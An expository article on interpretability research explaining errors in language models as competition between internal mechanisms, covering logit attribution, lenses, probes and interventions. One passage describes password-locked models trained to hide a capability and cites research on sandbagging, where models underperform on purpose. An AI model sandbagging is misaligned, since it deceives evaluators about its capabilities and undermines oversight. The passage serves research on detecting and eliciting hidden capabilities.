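# Model failures as competition between internal mechanisms

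## How one part of a language model can outweigh another

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact or a skill, but since about 2023, researchers who study the internal workings of these networks have offered another explanation for many errors. The model contains an active mechanism that would give the right answer, but another mechanism favors a different answer more strongly. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) named the idea in *Competition of Mechanisms*. A competition account of an error explains it in this way.

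The idea that one part of a model can outweigh another makes sense for transformers, the design behind most current language models, because of how they combine the outputs of their parts. It would hardly apply to an ordinary computer program, which follows one branch or another.

### From prompt to next token

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding. Each layer then adds to the vector at each token position, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the name "residual stream" for this vector.

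A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions. A head at the last token of a question computes a weight for each position up to its own, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the last token. The MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron", also known as the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and passes the results through a nonlinear function. Each number that comes out is the activation of one neuron, and it sets how much of a fixed vector, particular to that neuron, goes into the stream. The word "component" covers an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron, since each of them adds a vector to the stream. So for one layer:

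new stream = old stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP layer

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

The stream is a sum, and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, so each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each MLP layer and one for the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full formula. GPT-2 small, an old model that interpretability researchers still use often, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The logit for each of its roughly 50,000 tokens is therefore a sum of 157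 terms: 144 from heads, 12 from MLP layers and 1 from the embedding.

Some components add to a token's logit and others subtract from it, and the architecture doesn't require them to agree. Suppose a prompt falsely states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital. One head may copy "London" from the prompt and raise its logit, while an MLP layer raises "Warsaw" and a second head lowers "London". This can all happen in a single pass, and the unembedding matrix converts the sum of their outputs into logits. A component can also favour several words at once. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) breaks the output of an MLP layer into many small updates and finds that they often promote a concept, meaning a set of related tokens.

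### An example in numbers

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12.0 and its rival has 12.8. The ratio of their probabilities depends only on the logit difference, correct minus rival, which is −0.8. The rival is therefore e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as probable and gets about 69% of the probability the two share. A model that always outputs its most probable token will be wrong every time. If it samples from its probabilities instead, it will pick the correct token in about 31% of the cases where it picks one of the two.

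Suppose that one head adds 1.5 to the correct token's logit and nothing to the rival's. Multiplying that head's output by 1.6 raises its contribution to 2.4. The correct token's logit therefore rises from 12.0 to 12.9, overtaking the rival's 12.8, even though the model's weights haven't changed.

The effect of scaling a head depends on its net contribution to the difference between the two scores. If the same head also added 0.6 to the rival, its net contribution would be 0.9, and scaling it by 1.6 would close only 0.54 of the 0.8 gap. In general, a head with net contribution *d* reverses a gap *g* when the multiplier exceeds 1 + *g*/*d*. That threshold is about 1.53 if the head adds nothing to the rival and about 1.89 if it adds 0.6. Removing a component that adds 1.0 to the rival alone would also reverse the gap, by lowering the rival's score to 11.8.

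This arithmetic ignores normalisation and the effects of the change on later layers. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the model rescales the stream by a factor that depends on the stream's overall size. The last rescaling matters little in the example because it divides both logits by the same number, so, bias terms aside, it can change the size of the gap between them but not which is larger. The effect on later layers is more serious, because their outputs depend on the altered stream and may cancel part of the change.

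McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another often compensated. They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of whichever token is in the lead. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured such compensation for single heads. In their illustration, a head adds 0.5 directly to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2 because the rest of the network makes up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation they measured varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Normalisation accounted for possibly 30% of the compensation. These experiments removed components rather than amplifying them, but later layers could also offset part of the boost in the example. If they cancelled half of the added 0.9,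 the correct token would reach 12.45 and still lose.

The additive picture is also based on a particular design. Elhage and colleagues worked it out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, and set normalisation aside. It has carried over well to ordinary transformers, but some recent models depart from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a released model of 1.6 trillion parameters that replaces the single residual stream with several parallel ones. At every layer, matrices that depend partly on the input mix these streams. One can still write the final state as a sum if one holds the mixing matrices fixed, but each component's contribution then passes through all the later mixing before it reaches the output. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of this kind to study it, and they note that most interpretability methods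 assume a single stream and do not transfer directly.

### The competition account as an argument

That components can pull in different directions does not show that any given error came about because they did. A mechanism, in what follows, is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation, such as copying a token from the prompt. Spelled out, a competition account of an error has four premises:

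1. Presence: on this input, components that compute the right answer are active.
2. Rivalry: on the same input, other components promote a different answer.
3. Decision: the relative strength of the two settles the output, and not some fault further upstream.
4. Control: changing the balance between them changes the answer.

From these it is supposed to follow that the model erred because a rival outweighed a mechanism for the right answer.

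Showing that a mechanism for the correct answer is present during an error takes more than finding terms that favour the correct token. Each logit has 157 terms, so nearly any error will include some that do. For example, a head that raises the logit of every European capital raises "Warsaw" without computing the capital of Poland. The mechanism's contribution must also follow the right answer as the question changes, favouring "Warsaw" for Poland and "Oslo" for Norway.

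Describing a model failure as competition between mechanisms is informative only if different components promote the right and wrong answers. Whenever a model outputs the wrong token, something must have raised that token's logit, so this alone doesn't show competition. If the components that wrote the wrong answer also write the right answer on similar inputs, then a single mechanism went wrong, and calling it competition adds nothing.

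*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) gives an example of what Decision excludes. Qwen-2.5-72B was asked for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix and answered 323 instead of 83. Midway through its written working, it had put a minus sign where a plus belonged, and every later step was correct arithmetic on the corrupted expression. The token where the model wrote "323" is therefore the wrong place to look for a competition, because the computation there was sound and only its input was wrong. There may have been a competition at the sign. A competition account has to name the token at which one part of the model outweighed another. It also has to name the depth in the network where this happened, because a late layer that faithfully writes out a wrong intermediate result has not outweighed anything.

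The conclusion follows from the first three premises alone. The argument includes Control because Decision is a claim about what would have happened if the strengths had been different. Recording a model's activations can't establish that, so someone has to change the strengths and see what happens.

If an intervention fails to change the output, that does not refute the competition account, since the margin between the mechanisms may have been too large for the intervention to overcome. Agarwal and colleagues located the late layers that wrote the wrong signs in Microsoft's Phi-4 as well as in any other model, yet the intervention that reversed 13 of 14 such errors on one task in Llama-3.3-70B reversed almost none in Phi-4. About 15 layers in Phi-4 wrote the sign redundantly, with a median lead of 17.8 logits. A successful intervention proves little if the experimenter supplied the answer.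 Adding a large enough vector in the direction of "Warsaw" will make any model output "Warsaw", whether or not anything in the model was computing it. The test is evidence about competition only if the experimenter strengthens a mechanism already at work, or weakens its rival, and changes nothing else.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) make all four claims in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*. They gave four open models problems that need many repeated steps, such as tracking a state through up to 50 actions, and found that errors cluster at a few kinds of token. They argue that signals for the correct and the incorrect token coexist inside the model (presence and rivalry), and that certain heads in the shallow and middle layers cause the error by amplifying the wrong signal and suppressing the right one (decision). Removing a single such head often restores the right answer (control).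 Given the exact locations of the errors, their correction method raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct over seven tasks from 41.7% to 61.3%.

That is good evidence for control in a substantial share of the errors. But almost two fifths of the answers stayed wrong, and for those the account is still a conjecture. The case for presence is weaker in one respect. Li and colleagues looked for competing signals because the model was less certain at the tokens where it erred, but a model with no information about the answer would be uncertain too. Their results also place the competition fairly early in the network, since six of the ten late heads that contributed most to the answer were the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

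### Where the idea came from

The language of competition entered this literature through the narrower question of what a model does when its prompt contradicts its training. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, described memorised answers and answers given in the prompt as competing with one another, and found that rescaling certain individual attention heads shifted the outcome. The example of Poland and London is theirs. Ortu and colleagues came across that study in December 2023, in the last stage of their own project on the same kind of conflict. They complained that interpretability research had mostly looked for single mechanisms, copying in one paper and factual recall in another. They proposed to study how mechanisms interact and how one comes to dominate, and called this the "competition of mechanisms".

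Neither study was mainly about errors. The prompts used by Ortu and colleagues put the word "Redefine" before a false statement, so repeating that statement is not obviously a mistake. Yu and colleagues said that their task was ambiguous. A conflict between two defensible answers can explain why a model failed only if one answer was right and the model had it available.

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) made that claim in general form in *Failure by Interference*. They studied seven models of up to 7 billion parameters that miscount closing parentheses in code, and concluded that the failures came from faulty mechanisms overshadowing sound ones, rather than from a lack of sound ones. Most later work has also used open models, of up to about 70 billion parameters, because the methods need access to a model's internal activations. Results on these models cannot establish whether the strongest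 current systems fail in the same way.

### What depends on the diagnosis

If a mechanism for the right answer is present but outweighed, the obvious remedy is to strengthen the reliable components or weaken the ones that compete with them while the model runs, without changing its weights. Rai and colleagues strengthened the reliable components and took some models from 0% to around 100% on their parentheses task. If the mechanism is missing, this doesn't help, because a head that contributes nothing to the correct answer still contributes nothing when its output is multiplied by 1.6. The model then needs training or outside help, such as a calculator.

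The diagnosis also affects how to interpret a failed test. A wrong answer is a fair guide to what a model can do if the model lacks the skill, but not if a competing mechanism outweighed the skill by 0.8 logits, since a slightly different prompt might then reverse the answer.

However, training can build a new mechanism or just increase the weight of an existing one. So if further training fixes an error, that does not necessarily show that a mechanism was missing.

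## Telling an outweighed mechanism from a missing capability

From the outside, wrong answers look alike. Suppose a model reads a list in which the word "apple" appears ten times and, when a user asks how many, answers 8. At least five different things could have gone wrong:

1. Missing: no mechanism in the model works out the number of words, and 8 is just a common answer to questions of this sort.
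2. Outweighed: some components compute the count and raise the logit of "10", but others raise "8" by more.
3. Unread: the residual stream carries the count, but no later component turns it into support for the token "10".
4. Inherited: the model counts in writing, skips two words, and then correctly reports the total it reached.
5. Misapplied: a mechanism suited to another task, such as guessing the length of a typical list, produces the answer unopposed.

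An error comes from competition only when the correct mechanism is outweighed. A model that misapplies one mechanism may also have a proper counting mechanism that the input didn't activate. The model would still be capable of counting, but an inactive mechanism adds nothing to any logit, so it can't be outweighed.

These diagnoses apply to errors that recur. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls one failed question "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be ambiguous wording, an unlucky sample or a fault in the program that extracts the answer.

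### What it means to have a capability

Cognitive scientists distinguish what a system knows (competence) from what it does (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, urged researchers to apply it to machines. Infants know something about falling, since they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but this may only reflect poor motor control. Firestone contrasts infants with Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so researchers taught Nim sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, which makes it more likely that he lacked the competence itself.

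In both cases the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and tested for the ability again. This helps distinguish a missing mechanism from the other diagnoses, but it does not distinguish those diagnoses from each other. Poor motor control, for example, can hide an ability without any rival belief that toys float, so a gap between competence and performance need not come from a competition between mechanisms.

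The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that a model can do a task if there are some background conditions, such as a prompt format and a sampling procedure, under which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that the model has intentions. Their behavioural test is that the output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but it would still answer 57 if the user changed 23 to 24, so it was following the instruction and not adding.

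On a literal reading of the account, a model that never tries to do a task trivially satisfies the condition, because it has no failed attempts. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries to answer only a narrow range of questions, and suggest that evaluators may then have to look at its internal states.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) uses a rougher definition that is easier to apply. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across representative inputs, and possesses it if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask for the work of a professional translator but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also requires the model's probability of success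 to exceed a set threshold, which excludes lucky guesses.

These definitions all describe a model over a range of inputs or attempts. A competition account is about one input, and its first premise, presence, requires the right mechanism to be active on that input. Evidence that a model has a capability therefore only partly supports a competition account.

### Success after rewording

The list of apples comes from *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026), a study of five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Asked to count ten apples separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. The larger model answered 10 when the words were separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. Rewording the instruction helped less consistently. Of five phrasings, the original gave 14, two gave 8 and two gave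 the correct 10.

None of these changes gives away the answer, so they all count as reasonable prompts. But every list had ten items, so a model that always answered 10 after seeing a comma would do equally well. To rule this out, the test has to change the correct count. Venkatesh did this by replacing an apple with a banana, and with commas Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered 9. This is fair evidence that the model can count, at least around ten.

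The evidence for Llama-3.2-1B is much thinner. No delimiter helped the model. When Venkatesh replaced "apple" with a digit, the model correctly answered 10 for ten copies of "1" or "0", but answered 9 for ten copies of "7". Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model counts digits properly and fails only on words. But it got one of the three digits wrong, and every digit list had ten items, so the results could equally come from a habit of answering about 10.

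Even when a reworded prompt clearly succeeds, it doesn't show why the original wording failed. Commas may have removed a competing mechanism that was outweighing the count, or they may have activated a counting mechanism that had been inactive. Failure to find a working prompt is even weaker evidence because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, such a prompt may exist but be hard to find.

### Decoding the right answer with a probe

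A linear probe is a small linear model that a researcher trains to predict some property, such as the count, from a network's activations, without changing the network. Venkatesh trained probes on 13 prompts, with lists of 3 to 15 repeated words, and they recovered the count almost perfectly. In Llama-3.2-1B, the R² (the share of variation that a probe accounts for) was above 0.99 from the first layer onward. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count and that an MLP layer near the end, layer 14, overwrites it with "8".

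That conclusion is too strong for the smaller model. Only the list varied between prompts, so each extra word raised both the count and the prompt length by one. A probe that detected prompt length would do just as well. The logit lens, which reads the residual stream at an intermediate layer as if it were the final one, can test whether the count is in a form the output can use. When applied to the stream entering layer 14, it ranked "12" as the top number for every list Venkatesh tested, from 7 words to 15. If the count is present there, it does not yet favour the right token, which fits an unread answer better than an outweighed one.

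A second study shows how much a probe's success can depend on where the experimenter puts the information. In *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, Ootani (2026) trained networks of 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on a world with two objects, one on the left and one on the right, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. This world has 256 possible states, few enough to test them all. The training questions covered every attribute except the shape of the right-hand object. Some networks read a text description of the objects, while others received the same facts as a vector added to every token's embedding.

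No variant ended above chance (25%) on the question left out of training, although the input always determined the answer. In the networks that read text, a probe at the last token recovered the right-hand shape 28% of the time, no better than a control probe. In the networks that received the facts as a simple index-like code, the probe recovered that shape about 95% of the time, but the networks answered correctly in only 18% to 22% of cases. When the two shapes differed, these networks gave the left-hand shape in 71% to 87% of cases.

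Ootani then changed the objects and watched the output. When asked about the right, the networks with index-like codes matched the right-hand object's new shape about a fifth of the time and the left-hand object's new shape 71% to 86% of the time. When asked about the left, which they had trained on, they matched the left-hand object's new shape every time. The networks seem to have applied the mechanism for the left-hand question to the right-hand one. Nothing suggests that a mechanism for the right-hand shape was also active but outweighed.

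The probe's 95% accuracy does not suggest a mechanism for answering the question either. Ootani had added the vector at every position, including the one where the probe read the stream, so the probe could find the right-hand shape there even if the network had done nothing with it. Results from two other variants support this explanation. These networks received the facts in scrambled codes, from which a simple decoder could recover an attribute 95% and 58% of the time before the network had processed anything. Probes on the networks' activations reached 96% and 59%, so they were mostly detecting information already in the input. A mechanism for answering the question would have to select the right-hand shape because the question asks for it.

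When Ootani put a fifth of the omitted questions back into training, accuracy on the rest rose to 82–96% for the text and the more readable codes. We would expect this if the mechanism had been missing and training built it, but the earlier caution about training also applies here.

### One component that ranks the right answer first

Researchers can also look for a single head or MLP layer whose output favours the correct token during an error. This comes closer to showing that the mechanism is present, since the component is active on the same input the model gets wrong. The difficulty is that a model has many heads and layers to check.

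If a model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32) and each head favours one of two possible answers at random, one head is expected to be right on all of ten questions, and about 59 heads on at least 14 of twenty. If the answers are numbers from 1 to 10, about a hundred heads will favour the correct one on any single question. Researchers can guard against selecting heads that were right by chance by choosing them on one set of questions and scoring them on another. The search for reliable components in Rai and colleagues' parentheses study needs the same safeguard.

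Testing a mechanism on new questions doesn't show whether it computes the answer if all the questions have the same answer. Venkatesh identified an MLP layer in Llama-3.2-1B that shifts the model's top number to "8" for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words. On the eight-word list, the layer seems to count the words. Removing it changes the correct 8 to a 7, so an ablation on that list alone would seem to confirm this. Only varying the list's length shows that the layer has a fixed preference for 8.

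The search can also miss a mechanism made up of many components that each contribute a little, because there may be no single component that ranks the right answer first.

### An intervention that restores the answer

If a late MLP layer outweighs a correct count, removing that layer should make the model give the correct answer. But when Venkatesh set the layer's output to zero in Llama-3.2-1B, the model still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and it answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15. The layer affects the output, but removing it did not uncover a correct count. The probes were most accurate in this model, with an R² of 0.997 at that layer.

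The result was different in Llama-3.2-3B, where Venkatesh replaced the output of a late MLP layer, layer 26, with its average over lists of different words. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14. Before the replacement, the layer had output "14" for lists of 10, 11 and 12.

The replacement may itself have affected the answers, because this model answers 11 when it has to count ten different words. But a fixed average cannot by itself make the answers rise with the length of the list. Something else in the model was tracking the length, at least roughly, and the layer had been overriding it. The evidence for competition is therefore reasonably good in the 3-billion-parameter model, where the probes were slightly less accurate, and poor in the smaller one.

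The same reasoning helps to distinguish an intervention that releases the model's own answer from one that supplies the answer. If one unchanged intervention yields the right answer on questions with different answers, the information that distinguishes those questions must come from the model. A shift in the logit difference toward the correct answer is weaker evidence, because damaging the competing mechanism will cause that shift even when the model cannot produce the correct answer.

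### Models with a known hidden capability

Nobody knows the true diagnosis of a natural error, so it is hard to measure how often a criterion leads to the wrong one. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately hiding capabilities. They trained models to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. One 7-billion-parameter model could write code when given the password, but without it imitated the poor attempts of a 1-billion-parameter model. Anyone who tested it only with ordinary prompts would conclude that it lacked the skill, even though its weights demonstrably contain it.

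Further training uncovered the skill quickly. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so the model must already have had the skill. Other results also suggest that the skill didn't come from the examples. Models trained on the flawed answers of Llama-7B, an early open model, became more accurate than Llama-7B itself, and training on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in others.

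*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) aims to measure the difference between a latent capability and an absent one in bits. Both can start from the same performance, so the framework looks at how learning proceeds. Eliciting a latent capability may take very little data, while teaching a new one requires adding the missing information to the weights.

Password-locked models are probably an easy test for methods of recovering hidden capabilities. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that underperform on purpose, cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide a capability because of goals that emerged in training.

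A locked model also may not involve competition. Without the password, it may run the strong mechanism and suppress the result, or it may never start the strong mechanism. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a later version that leans toward the second arrangement, in which additional training makes the model's internal representations, and not only its output, differ when the password is absent. Both versions have the capability, but recovering it by training doesn't show whether it was active during a wrong answer.

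### Success on unseen inputs

A model that succeeds on questions it has never seen is not just repeating memorised answers, but it may still be using a shortcut that also works on those questions. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an older language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse once researchers wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer. New questions help detect a shortcut when the shortcut would get them wrong.

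Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding version of this test in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained a small GPT-2-type model from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, when GPT-4 still failed the harder ones. The training problems took at most 21 operations to solve and the test problems up to 32, and the two sets shared no solution patterns. The model was about 99% accurate on problems of familiar length and around 80% accurate on the hardest long ones. It plainly had a general method, so its remaining errors need an explanation other than a missing capability.

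Each problem defines a set of quantities in terms of one another and asks for one of them. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question asks for Y. A good solution computes X and then Y, and does not compute E. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether a quantity is needed for the answer and whether everything it depends on has already been computed. Because these probes have a little more freedom than linear probes, the researchers also tested them on a network with random weights, where they did much worse.

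The probe for readiness was right about 99% of the time over all quantities, but only 57% to 77% of the time on the first wrong quantity in a failed solution. In the remaining cases, the activations already marked the quantity as ready when it wasn't, before the model wrote the sentence that computed it. The pattern was stronger for unnecessary steps. The probe for need, which read the activations before the solution began, correctly marked these quantities as unneeded in only 17% to 49% of cases. In errors of this kind, the written step follows a plan that was already faulty, much as the later steps of the determinant in the previous section followed a misplaced minus sign.

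Ye and colleagues conclude that the model's mistakes stem mainly from such faults in its internal states. Their results for readiness alone support this less clearly. In most failed solutions, the probe still detected that the quantity was not ready, but the model computed it anyway. When the probe had to classify both need and readiness, it was right in 40% to 61% of cases. Many of the errors may therefore come from a signal that was unread or outweighed. To find out which, researchers would have to change the signal and see whether the next step changes.

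### The criteria against the diagnoses

The entries below give the result to expect from each criterion if the diagnosis is correct.

| Criterion | Missing | Outweighed | Unread | Inherited | Misapplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after rewording | Only by luck, or if the prompt supplies the answer | Likely if the new wording weakens the rival | Possible if the new wording gets the answer read | Possible if the new wording avoids the early mistake | Possible if the new wording engages a suitable mechanism |
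| A probe decodes the right answer | Possible if the probe picks up the input or a correlate such as length | Yes, where the mechanism writes its result | Yes | Usually not after the mistake | Possible if the input survives in the stream |
| One component ranks the right answer first | By luck, but not reliably on fresh questions | Often, unless the mechanism is spread over many components | No | Not at the final answer, but possibly where the mistake began | Only where the two tasks share an answer |
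| An intervention restores the answer | Only if it supplies the answer | Yes, by rescaling components already at work | Only if it creates a route to the output | Yes, if it acts at the early mistake | Only if it engages or supplies a suitable mechanism |
| Success on unseen inputs | No, beyond what a shortcut allows | Yes, where the rival is weak | Possible on inputs where the answer does get read | Yes, where no early mistake occurs | Yes, where the mechanism fits |

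## Following two rival answers through the layers

Researchers can apply the logit lens after every layer, rather than at only one as in the study of repeated apples, to plot how far one answer leads another at each depth. Competition accounts often begin with such a curve because it may show the right answer ahead midway through the network and behind at the end.

### The logit lens, layer by layer

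The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The lens applies the model's two final operations, normalisation and multiplication by the unembedding matrix U, to h(l), the residual stream after layer l:

logits(l) = U · norm(h(l))

This amounts to skipping all the later layers. In GPT-2, the readings from early layers were often nonsense or shallow guesses, and those from later layers were closer to the final prediction. For example, after "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", which later changed to a comma. The method can work because each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that favours a word at the end may also favour it earlier, though this isn't guaranteed.

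To compare two answers, one subtracts their logits. Normalisation divides the stream by its size, s(l), and multiplies each entry by a fixed factor. Let u be the correct token's row of U minus the rival's row, with those factors included. Then, bias terms aside, the correct answer's lead after layer l is

D(l) = u · h(l) / s(l)

In most models a layer adds its attention output first and its MLP output second. A reading between the two, D_mid(l), splits the layer's effect in half:

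change from attention = D_mid(l) − D(l−1)
change from MLP = D(l) − D_mid(l)

Suppose an eight-layer model has to count the p's in "apple". The correct token is "2" and the rival is "1". The readings below are invented.

| Layer | Change from attention | Change from MLP | Lead of "2" over "1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −0.2 |
| 1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | +0.9 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
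| 4 | +0.4 | +0.7 | +2.1 |
| 5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.8 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| 7 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| 8 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The model answers "1". After layer 4, "2" led "1" by 2.1, but thousands of other tokens could have ranked above both.

### The peak, the last change of sign and the effect of removal

The correct answer's lead peaks after layer 4 and then shrinks, but the correct answer stays ahead until layer 7, where the lead changes sign for the last time. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) uses a measure similar to this last change of sign, called prediction depth, which is the number of layers after which the model's top token stops changing.

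We can't tell from either number which layer the error depends on. If the effects simply added up, removing layer 7 would change the final score from −0.8 to +0.6 and fix the answer. Removing layer 6 would also fix it, with a final score of +0.1, even though "2" was still ahead when that layer finished. But McGrath and colleagues found that later layers often compensate for a removed layer. If layer 8 then subtracted 1.0 instead of 0.3, the model would still answer "1". *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) describes deleting layers one at a time from a model that processes sound. The model compensated for the loss of any single interior layer, and only layers at the two ends were irreplaceable.

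An early layer can change the final lead by more than its entry in the table. Suppose the MLP in layer 7 subtracts 1.2 only because the MLP in layer 1 has marked the question as one that usually has a small answer. Removing the layer 1 MLP would then undo both changes, −0.3 and −1.2, and raise the final lead to +0.7.

### Direct logit attribution

The lens reads the whole stream. Direct logit attribution reads the output of one component, c(i), and divides it by the size of the final stream:

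direct contribution of i = u · c(i) / s(final)

Rushing and Nanda hold the final normalisation fixed, so the direct contributions of all components add up to the final logit difference, apart from bias terms.

These contributions may not match the changes in a lens curve, because the lens rescales the stream separately at each depth. If "2" leads by 2.0 and an attention layer makes the stream 25% larger without writing anything along u, the lead drops to 1.6, even though the layer's direct contribution is zero. So a lead can shrink without any component writing against the answer.

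Direct logit attribution can also mislead, which is a particular problem for competition accounts. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a head in the first layer of a four-layer model. Two layers later, six of the eight heads wrote roughly the reverse of its output and together removed about 90% of it, apparently to free space in the stream for later use. When the model read "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it predicted "bottom", and by direct attribution the early head seemed to raise "bottom" over "top". But the head's attribution score stayed much the same when the researchers fed that head unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence to choose the word.

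A list of direct contributions would show one head promoting "bottom" and others opposing it, which looks just like rivalry. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another and measures the effect on the output. Their example comes from one head in a very small model, so it shows that the mistake can happen but not how often it does.

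### Artefacts of the vocabulary

The logit lens assumes that middle layers represent words in the same way as the last layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the lens often fails. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it systematically gave some tokens too much probability, with a bias of 4 to 5 bits in most layers. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess in more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read.

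They proposed the tuned lens, which first passes the stream through a learned matrix and offset for each layer:

tuned logits(l) = U · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) so that the reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the top guess was the correct next token 10.8% of the time with the logit lens and 19.0% with the tuned lens. After the last layer, both scored 39.0%. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), switching to the tuned lens made the first sign of one circuit visible six layers earlier. The layer at which an answer first appears therefore depends partly on which lens is used.

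The tuned lens learns to predict the final output, so it may report a predictable wrong answer before the layers that produce it have run, hiding a correct answer at intermediate layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the more general objection that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps. A newer method, the Jacobian lens, replaces A(l) with the average effect of small changes in h(l) on the final stream, measured over a thousand prompts. Anthropic researchers introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and report that its readings are still mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated their core claims on a 27-billion-parameter model, but *J Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found the Jacobian lens far worse than the plain logit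 lens.

Even an accurate reading may show a default rather than an answer the model worked out. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of top guesses after the first layer but only 33% of final predictions. On multiple-choice questions, the middle layers leaned toward option A. On a test of whether a text was positive or negative, "positive" led on average until the last layer. If the model wrongly answers "negative" on such a test, the curve will show the right answer leading and then losing, even though the model may never have worked it out.

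### Counting letters

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that models often compute how many times a letter occurs in a word, and that late layers then suppress the answer. They tested twelve open models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (3 and 7 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion), Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model had to supply the next token. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split equally among 1, 2 and 3.

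The models did little better than guessing, which would score 33%. The base Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1", while the base Llama models spread their answers almost evenly, whatever the word. Most instruction-trained versions alternated between "1" and "2" and scored around 40%.

Linear probes did much better. The researchers trained separate probes for each letter and tested them on unseen words. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers. At the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%. Datta and colleagues report that the probes could decode the count whether or not the model answered correctly.

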